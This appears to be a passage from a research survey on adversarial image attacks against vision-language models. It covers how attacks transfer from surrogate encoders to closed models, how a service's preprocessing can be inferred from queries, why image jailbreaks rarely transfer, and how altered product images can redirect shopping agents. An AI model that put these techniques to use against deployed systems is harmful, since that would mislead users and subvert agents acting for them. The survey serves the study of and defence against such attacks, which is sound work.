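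Correlation is a bigger concern when averaging over models. An attacker's surrogates aren't random draws from all possible encoders, and several CLIP models may share quirks that the victim lacks. Averaging can't remove a quirk that all the surrogates have. Averaging over views also can't make up for having only one surrogate, because μ may still be peculiar to that encoder.

A simple example shows what more surrogates can achieve. Suppose every encoder's gradient has a shared part with squared length 1 and a peculiar part with squared length 9, and that all the peculiar parts are at right angles to one another. One surrogate's gradient then has a cosine of 0.1 with the victim's. Averaging K surrogates shrinks the peculiar part's squared length to 9/K, so the cosine becomes

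1 / √(10 × (1 + 9/K))

This is 0.18 for four surrogates and 0.23 for ten, and it cannot exceed 0.32 because the victim's gradient has a component that no surrogate shares. The universal attack by Huang and colleagues showed similar diminishing returns as its pool of encoders grew.

Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, also split the surrogate's gradient into transferable and peculiar parts, but they try to filter out the peculiar part directly. Citing earlier work, they argue that this part lies mainly in the gradient's high frequencies, where values change rapidly between neighboring pixels. Their attack weakens these frequencies before each step. Unlike averaging, this can weaken quirks that all the surrogates share, but it also weakens any useful signal at high frequencies.

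### Cropping and local detail

M-Attack, the predecessor of M-Attack-V2, introduced random crops. At each step it takes one crop from the altered image and another from the target image, then moves the first crop's embedding towards the second's. An attack on the whole image can succeed on the surrogate with a pattern that works only at one position and scale. With random crops, the perturbation has to suggest the target's content in many parts of the image, which gives an unknown encoder more chances to respond to it.

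Zhao, Li and colleagues found that M-Attack's gradients were inconsistent between crops of the same image. When two crops overlapped by less than 80% of their combined area, their gradients in the shared region had a cosine similarity below 0.1. This happens because a ViT divides its input into a fixed grid of patches, so moving a crop by a few pixels changes what falls into every patch, which in turn changes how the patches influence one another. A ResNet-50's gradients were much more consistent.

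M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from several image crops at every step. Together with its other changes, this raised the cosine similarity between gradients at successive steps from almost 0 to about 0.2. In a test on 100 image pairs, removing the averaging reduced the attack's success rate on the commercial model GPT-6 Luna from 58% to 44%.

Cropping the target causes a different problem from cropping the altered image, because each new crop changes the goal of the attack rather than the view it is working on. If the target is a dog on a beach, one crop may contain mostly dog and the next only sand. To reduce this drift, M-Attack-V2 makes gentler changes to the target and adds a few other pictures with similar embeddings. Zhao, Li and colleagues support this with a theorem that compares upper limits on how far the goal can drift. A smaller upper limit for their method doesn't prove that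 the actual drift is smaller, but removing the extra pictures did weaken the attack.

### Matching patches

FOA-Attack takes local detail from the patch tokens instead of from crops. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) describe its successor, IAU-FOA, in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Like earlier attacks, both attacks match the embedding of the whole altered image to the target's. They also cluster each image's patch tokens by similarity and match the altered image's clusters to the target's. The match doesn't depend on position, so a dog on the left of one picture can correspond to a dog on the right of another.

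The matching uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to pair up two sets of weighted items. Suppose the altered image has a building cluster and a sky cluster, and the target has a dog cluster and a sky cluster, all with weight ½. If the cost is 0.1 for sky with sky, 0.9 for building with dog and 0.8 for either of the other pairs, the two possible complete matchings cost

- building–dog and sky–sky: ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5
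- building–sky and sky–dog: ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.8

The first is cheaper, so the attack pushes the building patches towards the dog patches.

FOA-Attack has to match every cluster completely, even a cluster with no good counterpart. Jia and colleagues argue that these forced matches follow incidental similarities in one surrogate that other encoders won't share. IAU-FOA relaxes the requirement for clusters whose matches look unreliable. This could also discard useful matches, since the region that least resembles the target may be the one that most needs to change.

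Researchers proposing rival methods have criticised both attacks. Yuan and colleagues argue that a cluster's centre averages similar patches and so loses the fine detail that local matching is meant to capture. They make a similar complaint about cropping, because each crop's class token is also a summary. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, object to how much computation optimal transport needs. They instead compare patches at the same position and keep only those that already match well. They also use the encoder's intermediate layers, choosing those whose gradients have a high cosine similarity with the gradient of the whole ensemble. This applies Demontis and colleagues' measure to the surrogates, where the attacker can compute it.

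IAU-FOA also gives more weight to the surrogate encoders on which the match is improving fastest. Huang and colleagues' universal attack does nearly the opposite, but selecting encoders at random worked almost as well there, so which encoders are in the ensemble may matter more than how they are weighted.

### Mixing families of surrogates

M-Attack-V2's standard ensemble contains only CLIP encoders, which all learned by matching images with captions. MPCAttack combines CLIP encoders with DINOv2 and InternVL, a VLM that learned to generate text about images. It aims to find changes that affect models trained in all three ways, so that the perturbation depends less on features specific to any one kind of training.

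In the ten-encoder comparison, perturbations computed on CLIP encoders scored an average of only 0.17 on DINOv2, so a CLIP ensemble may miss much of what a different kind of encoder responds to. Zhao, Li and colleagues tested whether a more varied ensemble would work better by adding DINOv2 and InternVL to M-Attack-V2's ensemble, with all other settings unchanged. The success rate on GPT-6 Astra rose from 60% to 73%. The ensemble also grew from four models to six, so part of the gain may have come from the number of models rather than their variety.

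## What the rest of the system does to the perturbation

A perturbation that moves the embeddings of every surrogate can still leave the victim's answer unchanged. The victim system may resize the image before encoding it, its projector and language model may make little use of the parts of the embedding that changed, or the user may ask about something the attack didn't affect.

### Resizing and tiling

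An attacker usually optimises an image at the surrogate's input size, often 224 by 224 pixels. If the victim uses another size, it resizes the image by calculating new colour values from the old ones. Shrinking an image removes fine patterns first. For example, if the victim halves the image by averaging neighbouring pairs of values, changes of +8, −8, +8 and −8 become 0 and 0, while changes of +8, +8, −8 and −8 become +8 and −8 and keep their full strength.

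Enlarging the image keeps more of the pattern but spreads it over more patches. An encoder with 14-pixel patches divides a 224-pixel square image into 256 patches. If the victim enlarges the image to 448 pixels, an encoder with the same patch size divides it into 1,024 patches, each covering an area 7 pixels wide in the original, so a pattern that filled one patch on the surrogate now falls across four.

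Some newer VLMs, including Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL, accept images at close to their original size, which avoids much of this distortion. Other systems cut a large image into tiles and encode each one separately. The encoder then can't pass information between tiles, so changes in one corner no longer affect tokens across the whole image.

Commercial services rarely document these steps, but Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) showed in *Steal the Patch Size* that an attacker can work them out from ordinary queries. They sent VLMs a grid of coloured squares and asked how many cells it had on each side. When the cell width is a multiple of the patch size, every edge falls between two patches. Each patch then contains a single colour, so its token carries almost no sign of an edge, and the model's accuracy drops sharply. If the drops come at cell widths of 14, 28 and 42 pixels, the patches are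 14 pixels wide.

A system that resizes every image to a fixed size hides this pattern, but an attacker can restore it by placing the grids on a blank canvas of constant width. For a canvas L pixels wide, a fixed input size S and a patch size P, the drops come every

T = PL/S

pixels. With a 672-pixel canvas and drops every 28 pixels, S/P is 672/28 = 24. This fits a 336-pixel input with 14-pixel patches, but also a 384-pixel input with 16-pixel patches. To choose between such candidates, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues resized their test images to each size before sending them, and checked which version more often gave the same answers as the originals.

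The method recovered these details for open Qwen-VL models and for commercial GPT and Claude models. It assumes that the service doesn't crop images, which an attacker can check by putting markers near the edges. An attacker who knows the input size can optimise the perturbation for that size, so that resizing distorts it less. They can also make an image that fools one VLM but not another with different preprocessing.

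JPEG compression, which developers can also use as a defence, discards fine detail in a similar way. It reduced the success rate of Zhang, Bai and colleagues' attack on LLaVA from 55.4% to 34.2%. Zhao, Li and colleagues' M-Attack-V2 lost less, falling from 99% to 97% on GPT-4o and from 97% to 82% on Gemini 2.5, but its perturbation budget was 16/255, twice that of the attack on LLaVA.

### Shifts of the patch grid

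A system that keeps the image at its original size may still shift it. If it adds 7 pixels of padding on the left, every 14-pixel patch contains half of one original patch and half of the next. According to Zhao, Li and colleagues, even a shift of less than a pixel can change the direction of the gradients.

The low similarity measured between the gradients of overlapping crops shows that the best next change to a perturbation depends on the position of the grid, but not how much of a finished perturbation's effect survives a shift. An attack optimised at a single position could lose most of its effect, while one optimised over random crops has already been adjusted to work at many positions.

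Wang, Ma and colleagues argue that matching a full-resolution target from the start gets the perturbation stuck on fine detail specific to the surrogate. Their attack starts with a coarse version of the target and restores the detail in stages. The perturbation itself can still contain fine detail, however, so resizing could remove part of it.

### The projector

In theory, a projector can discard some changes in the patch tokens. In *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023) attacked the encoders of three VLMs and measured how often the closest COCO caption was one of the image's own. They compared captions with the image itself to test the encoder, and with the model's description of the image to test the VLM.

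The attacks were PGD, with a budget of 8/255, and Carlini-Wagner (CW), which looks for a small change that is just enough to reverse the encoder's decision. The table shows how much of its original score each model lost.

| VLM | Encoder, PGD | VLM, PGD | Encoder, CW | VLM, CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 82% | 64% | 39% | 10% |
| BLIP-2 | 98% | 96% | 34% | 29% |
| InstructBLIP | 98% | 95% | 34% | 27% |

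BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP use a projector called a Q-Former, which condenses the patch tokens into a small set of vectors, while LLaVA's projector converts every token. The two Q-Former models lost almost as much as their encoder, and LLaVA lost noticeably less, even though condensing the tokens might be expected to discard more of the perturbation.

The attacks' target may explain this better than the projectors do. Cui and colleagues attacked the embeddings that each encoder uses to match images with text. In CLIP, this embedding comes from the class token, which LLaVA's language model never receives. For the other two VLMs, they computed the text embeddings with part of the Q-Former, so those attacks may have more directly targeted what the language model receives.

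Mei and colleagues found that the damage from their attack levelled off at a perturbation budget of about 8/255, and suggested that a gap between the encoder's output and the projected tokens caused this. A simpler explanation is that captioning scores had already collapsed at 4/255, leaving little room for further damage.

### Which parts of the image matter

A language model doesn't rely equally on every patch token it receives. Zhang, Bai and colleagues compared which patches are important to different models. They took the top 20% of patches from each model's importance map and divided the number that appeared in both sets by the number that appeared in either. They also measured how well the full rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

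| Maps compared | Overlap of top 20% | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP and CLIP-B/16 | 0.095 | −0.07 |
| SigLIP and CLIP-L/14 | 0.156 | 0.16 |
| SigLIP and Grad-ECLIP | 0.164 | 0.21 |
| LLaVA and CLIP-B/16 | 0.109 | 0.02 |
| LLaVA and CLIP-L/14 | 0.112 | 0.03 |
| LLaVA and Grad-ECLIP | 0.223 | 0.33 |

Some of these overlaps are no better than chance. Two random selections of 20% would share 4% of all patches and cover 36% between them, which gives an overlap of 0.11. LLaVA's important patches therefore matched those of CLIP-L/14 about as well as a random selection would, even though LLaVA contains an encoder of that type. The maps may exaggerate the disagreement because they are based on attention, and a model can attend to a patch without relying on it.

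Grad-ECLIP uses CLIP's gradients to find the patches that best match a given caption. Its overlap of 0.223 with LLaVA means that about 36% of LLaVA's top patches were also among Grad-ECLIP's, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues then hid patches and checked how many of the caption's keywords survived. Hiding random patches did moderate damage, and hiding the same number chosen by Grad-ECLIP consistently did more. A language model can apparently write much the same caption without many of the patches, so an attack that changes only those patches will have little effect. VT-Attack, the method from *Break the Visual Perception*, changed only 41% of the patches in the fifth most relevant to the caption, and the size of its changes barely correlated with relevance.

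An attack that changes tokens everywhere can work even when the encoder and the language model treat different regions as important. Mei and colleagues ruined LLaVA's captions without knowing which regions its language model used. The location of the changes probably matters more when the attacker uses a surrogate encoder, since only part of the perturbation may affect the victim's encoder.

### Results on open models

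Zhang, Bai and colleagues designed Grounding-Driven Attack (GDA) to concentrate on caption-relevant regions. It pushes the image's embeddings away from those of the caption and the clean image, with an extra push for patches that match the caption's nouns. It also permits larger changes in those regions. Its budget of 8/255 is an average over all pixels, so some pixels can change by more than 8/255.

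GDA was tested on 1,000 photographs, with one CLIP-L/14 encoder as the surrogate. An attack succeeded if another VLM judged that the victim's caption no longer described the clean photograph. GDA was also run against three of the victims with a uniform limit of 8/255 per pixel.

| VLM | Type of encoder | VT-Attack | GDA, same limit for every pixel | GDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP-L/14 | 99.8% | – | 99.8% |
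| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP-L/14 | 46.0% | 48.8% | 55.4% |
| InternVL3 | InternViT | 31.6% | 35.4% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Native-resolution ViT | 31.4% | 31.2% | 39.0% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 27.6% | – | 38.6% |
| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | 28.2% | – | 33.2% |

When every pixel had the same limit, GDA matched VT-Attack on Qwen2.5-VL and beat it by 3 to 4 points on LLaVA and InternVL3. Most of its advantage therefore came from distributing the budget unevenly. This supports the idea that location matters, but the full attack was allowed to vary the limit between pixels and its rivals were not.

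GDA was less successful on InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL than on LLaVA, and a mismatch between encoders could account for the whole difference. On LLaVA, changing only the surrogate lowered GDA's success rate from 55.4% with CLIP-L/14 to 36.6% with CLIP-B/16, 34.2% with SigLIP and 19.6% with DINOv2. The paper gives no failure rate for clean images, so some of these successes may be ordinary captioning mistakes. The weakest attack on LLaVA scored 16.0%, so such mistakes could account for up to about 16 percentage points.

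The gap between OpenFlamingo and LLaVA is harder to explain, since the paper lists both as using CLIP-L/14. But OpenAI released this encoder in a 224-pixel and a 336-pixel version, with different weights. OpenFlamingo uses the first and LLaVA-1.5 the second. If the surrogate was the 224-pixel version, only OpenFlamingo was in the shared-encoder setting. LLaVA would also have enlarged the image, so each of its patches would have covered about 9 pixels of the original image's width instead of 14.

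OpenFlamingo is also a weaker model. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, it misclassified 54.0% of clean images, compared with 7.2% for LLaVA, so some of its failures may have had little to do with the attack.

### The wording of the question

An altered image can produce a wrong answer to one question and a correct answer to another. In an example from Cui and colleagues, the attack pushed a photograph of two sheep away from the text "a photo of a sheep". LLaVA gave wrong answers about the sheep but could still answer questions about other parts of the scene. It also answered correctly about the sheep when the question supplied more context. The researchers used this to improve classification of attacked images by adding questions about whether particular objects were present.

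Their attack reduced the encoder's accuracy at matching images with captions by 99.73%, but it reduced the VLMs' accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of science questions that often include background text, by only 8.10%. The small drop is weak evidence of robustness, because a language model can answer some of these questions from the text alone, which the attack doesn't change.

### Captioning and question answering

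Mei and colleagues also found that their attack damaged question answering less than captioning. The table shows average scores for OpenFlamingo and two sizes of LLaVA. TextVQA contains questions about writing in the image, VQAv2 contains general questions, and POPE contains questions about whether an object is present.

| Dataset | Task | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Fall at 4/255 |
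|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Captioning | 104.8 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 94.5% |
| Flickr30k | Captioning | 71.6 | 9.5 | 5.1 | 92.9% |
| TextVQA | Questions | 33.3 | 12.9 | 8.1 | 75.7% |
| VQAv2 | Questions | 66.2 | 39.5 | 36.3 | 45.2% |
| POPE | Yes-or-no questions | 78.1 | 51.9 | 49.0 | 37.3% |

They suggest that the language model attends more to the image, and less to the user's words, when it writes a caption than when it answers a question. In their measurements, the average attention from the output to the image tokens was 0.10 for COCO captions and 0.08 for VQAv2 questions. Attention to the instruction tokens was 0.35 for captions and 0.47 for questions.

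The differences are in the expected direction, but a change from 0.10 to 0.08 seems too small to explain a gap of almost 50 percentage points. The explanation also doesn't account for the contrast between TextVQA and VQAv2, since the user asks a question in both. An attack with access to all of LLaVA-1.5-7B reduced its TextVQA score from 37.1 to 0.0, so attention to the question doesn't prevent an image from ruining the answer.

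Guessing explains the pattern better. A model with no useful information from the image can still answer some VQAv2 questions correctly, especially yes-or-no questions, but it is unlikely to guess the text on a sign. The scores for individual models fit this explanation. On VQAv2, OpenFlamingo and the two LLaVA models scored 48.5, 74.5 and 75.6 before the attack, but all three scored between 32.8 and 38.4 under attack. Doubling the budget from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered the average by only about 3 points, as expected if the models were already close to guessing.

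If a model could score 35 points by guessing, the image's contribution to the average VQAv2 score would have fallen from 31.2 points to 1.3, a 96% loss and as severe as the damage to captions. The 35 is an assumption, but researchers could measure the true figure by asking the same questions without the images.

On other VLMs, question answering may not withstand the attack better than captioning. When Zhang, Bai and colleagues ran GDA on TextVQA, the share of wrong answers rose from 19.4% to 58.4% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 8.0% to 56.2% for Kimi-VL. Both increases are about as large as the models' failure rates on captions, or larger. The two tests use different criteria, since a caption only has to be a plausible description, while the answer to a question about text in an image has to be correct.

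On the same test, the attack raised LLaVA's error rate much less, from 51.2% with clean images to 64.2% with altered ones.

### Whether reasoning helps

Many newer models reason at length before they answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects robustness in OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. More reasoning made the models more robust against a variety of attacks, and in many cases the attacks' success rate approached zero, although there were important exceptions.

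A wrong embedding is hard to correct with more reasoning, because the model is reasoning from information that is already wrong. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), LLaVA-1.5 described adversarial images and Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified them from the descriptions. A large reasoning budget did not improve Claude's accuracy. However, Claude received only text, so this test doesn't show what a model could do if it examined the image itself.

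Zhao, Li and colleagues tried M-Attack-V2 on GPT-o3, an OpenAI model from 2025 that can reason about images and zoom in on parts of them. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded on 98% of images. The success test was fairly loose, and only 23% of the answers matched all the keywords for the target image. Still, GPT-o3's reasoning did little to stop the attacker's content from reaching the answer.

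More reasoning made no clear difference to the attack on GPT-5 either. It succeeded 100% of the time at low reasoning effort, 96% at medium and 99% at high. With 100 image pairs, differences this small could be due to chance.

Zooming in could help a model resist the perturbation more than further reasoning about the same tokens would, because the encoder processes the enlarged region again at a new scale and with a new patch grid. But M-Attack-V2 optimizes its perturbations over random crops, which prepares them for such changes. In one example, GPT-o3 flagged the centre of the image as uncertain and zoomed in on it, but its final answer still described something close to the attacker's target.

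## Changing what a model sees and dictating what it says

Altered images can make VLMs describe the wrong thing even when the attacker has no access to the model. Other altered images, called jailbreaks, control the answer itself, for example by making a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Jailbreaks work reliably on models whose weights the attacker holds, but two studies from 2024 found that they almost never worked on any other model.

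### Tests on more than 40 models

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 open VLMs. Most came from Prismatic, a suite of models that differ in their vision encoder, language model or training data. The researchers optimised each image to work with many harmful requests, and another model scored how harmful and how useful the answers were.

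Every image worked on the model it was made for but failed on clearly different models. Sharing a vision encoder, language model or kind of safety training made no difference. Images optimised against eight VLMs at once worked on all eight but on no others, and attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one. With image classifiers, by contrast, Liu, Chen and colleagues had substantially improved targeted transfer by attacking four networks together.

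A mismatch between encoders can't explain why attacks fail to transfer between VLMs with the same vision encoder. That encoder stays frozen in training, so the attacker is in the shared-encoder setting. The victim's projector receives the same perturbed features as the source model's projector, but they have a different effect from there on.

To find out how similar two models must be for an attack to transfer, Schaeffer and colleagues made an adversarial image using one VLM and tested it on near-copies. All of the models started from the same encoder, language model and untrained projector.

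| How the target's training differed | Score without attack | Score with attack |
|---|---|---|
| No difference (the attacked model) | – | about 87.5% |
| Additional training data | about 15% | 40–60% |
| Two more passes through the same data | about 30% | about 40% |
| Projector trained alone first | – | No transfer |

Attacking eight near-copies together brought the score close to its maximum on most held-out targets, but the attack still failed on the model whose projector had been trained in a separate first stage. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that how image information enters the language model plays a critical role.

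They also suggested that an image gives the optimiser too much freedom. A text attack with 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10^104 possible values, while a 512-pixel square image has about 10^1,900,000, so an image attack can exploit the quirks of eight models at once without finding anything they share with a ninth. But attacks that change what a model sees transfer even under a budget of 8/255 on a 224-pixel image, which still allows about 10^185,000 versions, so the number of options can't explain the difference by itself.

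*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) reports the same failure in Chameleon, a different kind of model. Chameleon converts images into discrete tokens and processes them together with text tokens, instead of using a separately trained CLIP encoder and projector. The researchers made jailbreak images on the 7-billion-parameter version, where the best ones worked for 72.5% of 80 test requests. They then tried the images on two other models.

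| Attack made on Chameleon-7B | Chameleon-30B | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Jailbreak images | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Best text attack | 6.3% | 41.3% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the difference between 8.8% and 10.0% is one request. The researchers set no limit on how much the images could change, so too small a perturbation budget can't be the reason.

Some of these results are weak evidence about transfer, however. To compute gradients, Rando and colleagues replaced part of Chameleon-7B with an approximation, and in a related test one of their two types of image stopped working when they restored the original part. Images that fail on the model they came from are unlikely to work on another. The other type kept a success rate of 47.5% on the unmodified model, so its failure to transfer is better evidence. Chameleon-30B was also a hard target, since it refused 98.8% of the requests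 without any attack.

### Two networks with rotated representations

Several of the same researchers later proposed an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representation. They argue that input attacks can transfer because similar models compute similar functions, whereas representation attacks usually can't because each model represents its inputs in its own way.

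They prove this for a simple case. Let a network compute

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ turns the input x into a vector of H numbers and w is a vector of weights. A second network uses a rotated version of the same representation, Q⁻¹φ(x), and compensates with the weights Qᵀw. Its output is

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x)

The two networks agree on every possible input, including x + δ, so any attack on the input transfers perfectly.

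Now suppose the attacker adds a vector d directly to the representation. The first network's output changes by w · d, and the second network's by (Qᵀw) · d = w · (Qd). If d can have length ε at most, the most effective choice against the first network is εw/‖w‖, which changes its output by ε‖w‖. The share of this effect that survives in the second network is

R = (w · Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. In two dimensions, a rotation of 60 degrees leaves half the effect and one of 90 degrees leaves none. A rotation of 120 degrees gives −0.5, so the attack moves the second network's output in the wrong direction.

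In high dimensions, a random rotation almost always leaves w and Qw nearly at right angles. Qw is equally likely to point in any direction, so R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of that vector's H coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so R² averages 1/H. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so R itself averages zero. For large H, its average size, ignoring the sign, is about

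√( 2 / (πH) )

With 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.012, so the attack typically keeps 1.2% of its strength. Half the time, that remainder works against the attacker.

The paper describes the harm as falling exponentially with the number of dimensions, but by its own formula the average falls only as 1/√H, so four times as many dimensions halve it. What falls exponentially is the chance of a large effect:

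P(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp( −(H − 1)t² / 2 )

With 4,096 dimensions, the chance of keeping even a tenth of the effect is less than three in a billion.

### Tests on classifiers, language models and VLMs

Real networks differ by more than a rotation, so Gupta and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Perturbations to the pixels worked almost as well on other classifiers as on the ones they were optimised against. Perturbations to the values at a hidden layer worked on the classifiers they were optimised against but transferred little or not at all to others, even when optimised against seven classifiers together. The occasional exceptions came from the earliest layer tested, where the networks may not have diverged much.

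For language models, the researchers optimised vectors that enter the model directly in place of text. They tested these on eight models, grouped by vector length. The attacks rarely affected models other than the one attacked. Their success on the attacked model varied widely between runs, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

Closely related language models were an exception. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved versions along the way, which gave them 13 models including the original. Attacks on the internal vectors transferred consistently among these models. For any two of them, the vectors for the same text had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

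They also compared the models using CKA, a similarity score. Fine-tuned relatives scored above 0.99, but so did some unrelated pairs. CKA is a poor guide here, probably because rotating a representation doesn't change its score. The two networks in the proof would score perfectly, even though an attack on one representation almost never works on the other. The nearest-neighbour scores behind the idea that models' representations are converging are also unaffected by rotation, so convergence of that kind wouldn't be enough to make representation attacks transfer.

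Gupta and colleagues attacked the text input of VLMs, optimising a string against two Prismatic models and testing it on 14 others. Its success rate on those models ranged from 0% to 100%, with some sign of better transfer between models that shared a language model. An attack that defeats one VLM's safety training can therefore defeat another's, at least when the attack is text.

They then bypassed the encoder and projector and optimised the vectors that enter the language model in place of an image. These attacks also transferred. The researchers also compared the outputs of different VLMs' projectors for the same ordinary images and found that no two projectors gave similar outputs. However, VLMs with the same language model represented the images similarly again by that model's final layer. They conclude that the projector prevents image jailbreaks from transferring.

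### Applying the explanation to encoder-based attacks

The proof doesn't establish that conclusion. Its representation attack adds a vector inside the network, which nobody can do to a deployed system. An image jailbreak changes pixels, so it is an input attack under the proof's definitions. If two VLMs computed the same function of images and text, the jailbreak would work equally well on both, even if their projectors differed. Gupta and colleagues predict the opposite by treating text as a VLM's real input and images as disturbances to its internal state, an analogy that needs its own evidence.

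Encoder-based attacks are a useful test because the attacker measures success in a representation but changes the pixels. Suppose the victim's encoder is a rotated copy of the surrogate, with f_V(x) = Q⁻¹f_S(x). A rotation doesn't alter angles, so for any target image t,

cos( f_V(x + δ), f_V(t) ) = cos( f_S(x + δ), f_S(t) )

If the victim's embeddings differ from the surrogate's only by a rotation, an altered image that matches its target on the surrogate matches it equally well on the victim, because the victim's encoder computes its own embeddings of both. The same rotation would ruin a vector added to the representation. Encoder-based attacks therefore need the two encoders to respond to the perturbation in the same way, but not to use the same coordinates. The failures between CLIP's Vision Transformer and ResNet versions show that encoders often respond differently.

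The explanation also fits poorly with attacks on a shared encoder. Mei and colleagues ruined the captions of both sizes of LLaVA without using either model's projector or language model. If differences between projectors stopped image attacks in general, these attacks should have failed too. An explanation must account for why such differences block a jailbreak but not an attack that changes what the image appears to show.

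### Shared meanings and model-specific routes

One possible answer is that VLMs interpret the content of images similarly but differ in how an unusual image leads to a particular response. None of these studies tests this interpretation directly. Every VLM learns from ordinary images and correct descriptions of them, so any VLM built on a given encoder must produce text about a cat when it receives the embedding of a cat photograph. No training data teaches VLMs a common response to the strange embeddings that a jailbreak attack finds.

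Like the two encoders in the earlier two-pixel example, two downstream models can agree on all ordinary images and still react differently to an attack. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, u and v, and v is zero for every ordinary photograph. One downstream model computes u + 5v and another computes u − 5v. An attacker who optimises against the whole first model will mostly change v, because the output is five times as sensitive to v as to u. Raising v by 1 adds 5 to the first model's output and subtracts 5 from the second's. An attacker who instead aims for the embedding of another ordinary photograph has no reason to change v, which is zero there too, so the attack changes u and both models respond equally.

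On this account, having the downstream weights can make an attack stronger on one model but less likely to transfer to others. The segmentation attacks by Hu, Gu and colleagues fit this pattern. They transferred poorly when computed on a complete model, even though they had no safety training to overcome.

Gupta and colleagues' experiments also fit this explanation. Text that defeats safety training can transfer between models, so the response isn't specific to one model. Attacks that start after the projector also transfer. Models differ in the route from the image to that response. *Jailbreak in Pieces*, which divides an attack between an image and accompanying text, needs the weights of the vision encoder but not those of the language model.

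In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) separated two outcomes that a single success rate often combines. They used two existing attacks together to alter photographs, within a budget of 16/255. The altered photographs were meant to make a VLM include a chosen phrase, such as a web address, in its answer to a harmless question. They collected 6,615 pairs of answers to clean and altered photographs from four open VLMs.

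The answers changed measurably in 66.4% of pairs, and a judge model rated the change as substantial or complete in 46.6%. Only 50 pairs (0.76%) contained anything related to the attacker's phrase, and two contained the phrase itself or a near copy. The few successes were mostly on screenshots and documents, where a model would normally transcribe text.

The victims included models that Liu and Lao had used to compute the attack, so this wasn't a clean test of transfer. The low rate is in one way more striking because the attacker had some of the victims' weights. But the second stage of the attack used a general-purpose network to convert the signal into a perturbation, and they found that this partly erased the phrase. The low rate may reflect that loss more than any general difficulty in controlling a VLM's words.

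A model may read an instruction in an image correctly and still not follow it. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) reports that text in an image does not necessarily override a user's explicit request to a VLM, although an attack that adapted to the model's responses succeeded.

Other evidence also suggests that the two kinds of attack are not sharply divided. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports image jailbreaks that transfer between models, and attributes earlier failures to overfitting to a single surrogate. Overfitting to one model can't fully explain those failures, since Schaeffer and colleagues' ensembles of eight models also failed. But the newer result means that the 2024 failures were due at least partly to the methods of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues had said they were not claiming that such attacks couldn't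 exist.

The comparison is also imperfect because most attacks on perception pursue one target in one image, while Schaeffer and colleagues wanted a single image that would work with any harmful request. Gupta and colleagues list three ways that studies reporting transfer had an easier task. Some changed the image's visible content, some provoked generally toxic text without making the model follow instructions, and some aimed at one specific output. They place the 2023 attacks by Zhao, Pang and colleagues in the last group, along with a 2025 paper by Kai Hu and colleagues, *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Black-Box Vision-Language Models*. They say it remains unclear which difference matters most.

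### Web agents that act on what they see

If a model acts on what it sees, an attacker may be able to change its actions without controlling its words. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a white phone, and a seller alters a photograph of a black phone so that the phone looks white to the agent. The agent buys the black phone while following its instructions. It has no reason to refuse, because neither the request nor the purchase is harmful in itself.

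In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) built 200 similar tasks on working copies of a shopping site, a classifieds site and a forum. The attacker aimed either to change a fact, such as an item's colour, or to redirect the agent, for example by making it add an item to the basket. The attacker could alter one image, which filled less than 5% of the page, by up to 16/256.

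In the test that needed no weights from the victim model, Wu and colleagues optimised the image against four public CLIP encoders and tried it on two agents built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. One agent had GPT-4o caption each image, then worked from the captions and a screenshot. The attack produced a misleading caption 38% of the time, and the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 19% of tasks. The other agent used the screenshot without captions and carried out the attacker's goal in 10% of tasks. Misperceiving the image therefore did change what the agents did, but only about half of the misleading captions led to the action the attacker wanted.

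The paper's headline rate of 67% comes from an easier setting, in which the agent used GPT-4V, an older model, and a separate captioning model whose weights the attacker had. With those weights, Wu and colleagues could make the captioner output sentences of their choice, including instructions to the agent. When the agent used GPT-4o, 92% of captions contained the attacker's text, but the agent carried out the attacker's goal in only 31% of tasks.

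To see why the attack without captions was weak, the researchers placed one altered image and three ordinary ones on a blank page and asked the model to pick the one that matched the attacker's description. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Width of image and of page, in pixels | No other text | With text describing the original image |
|---|---|---|
| 128 and 2,048 | 29% | 13% |
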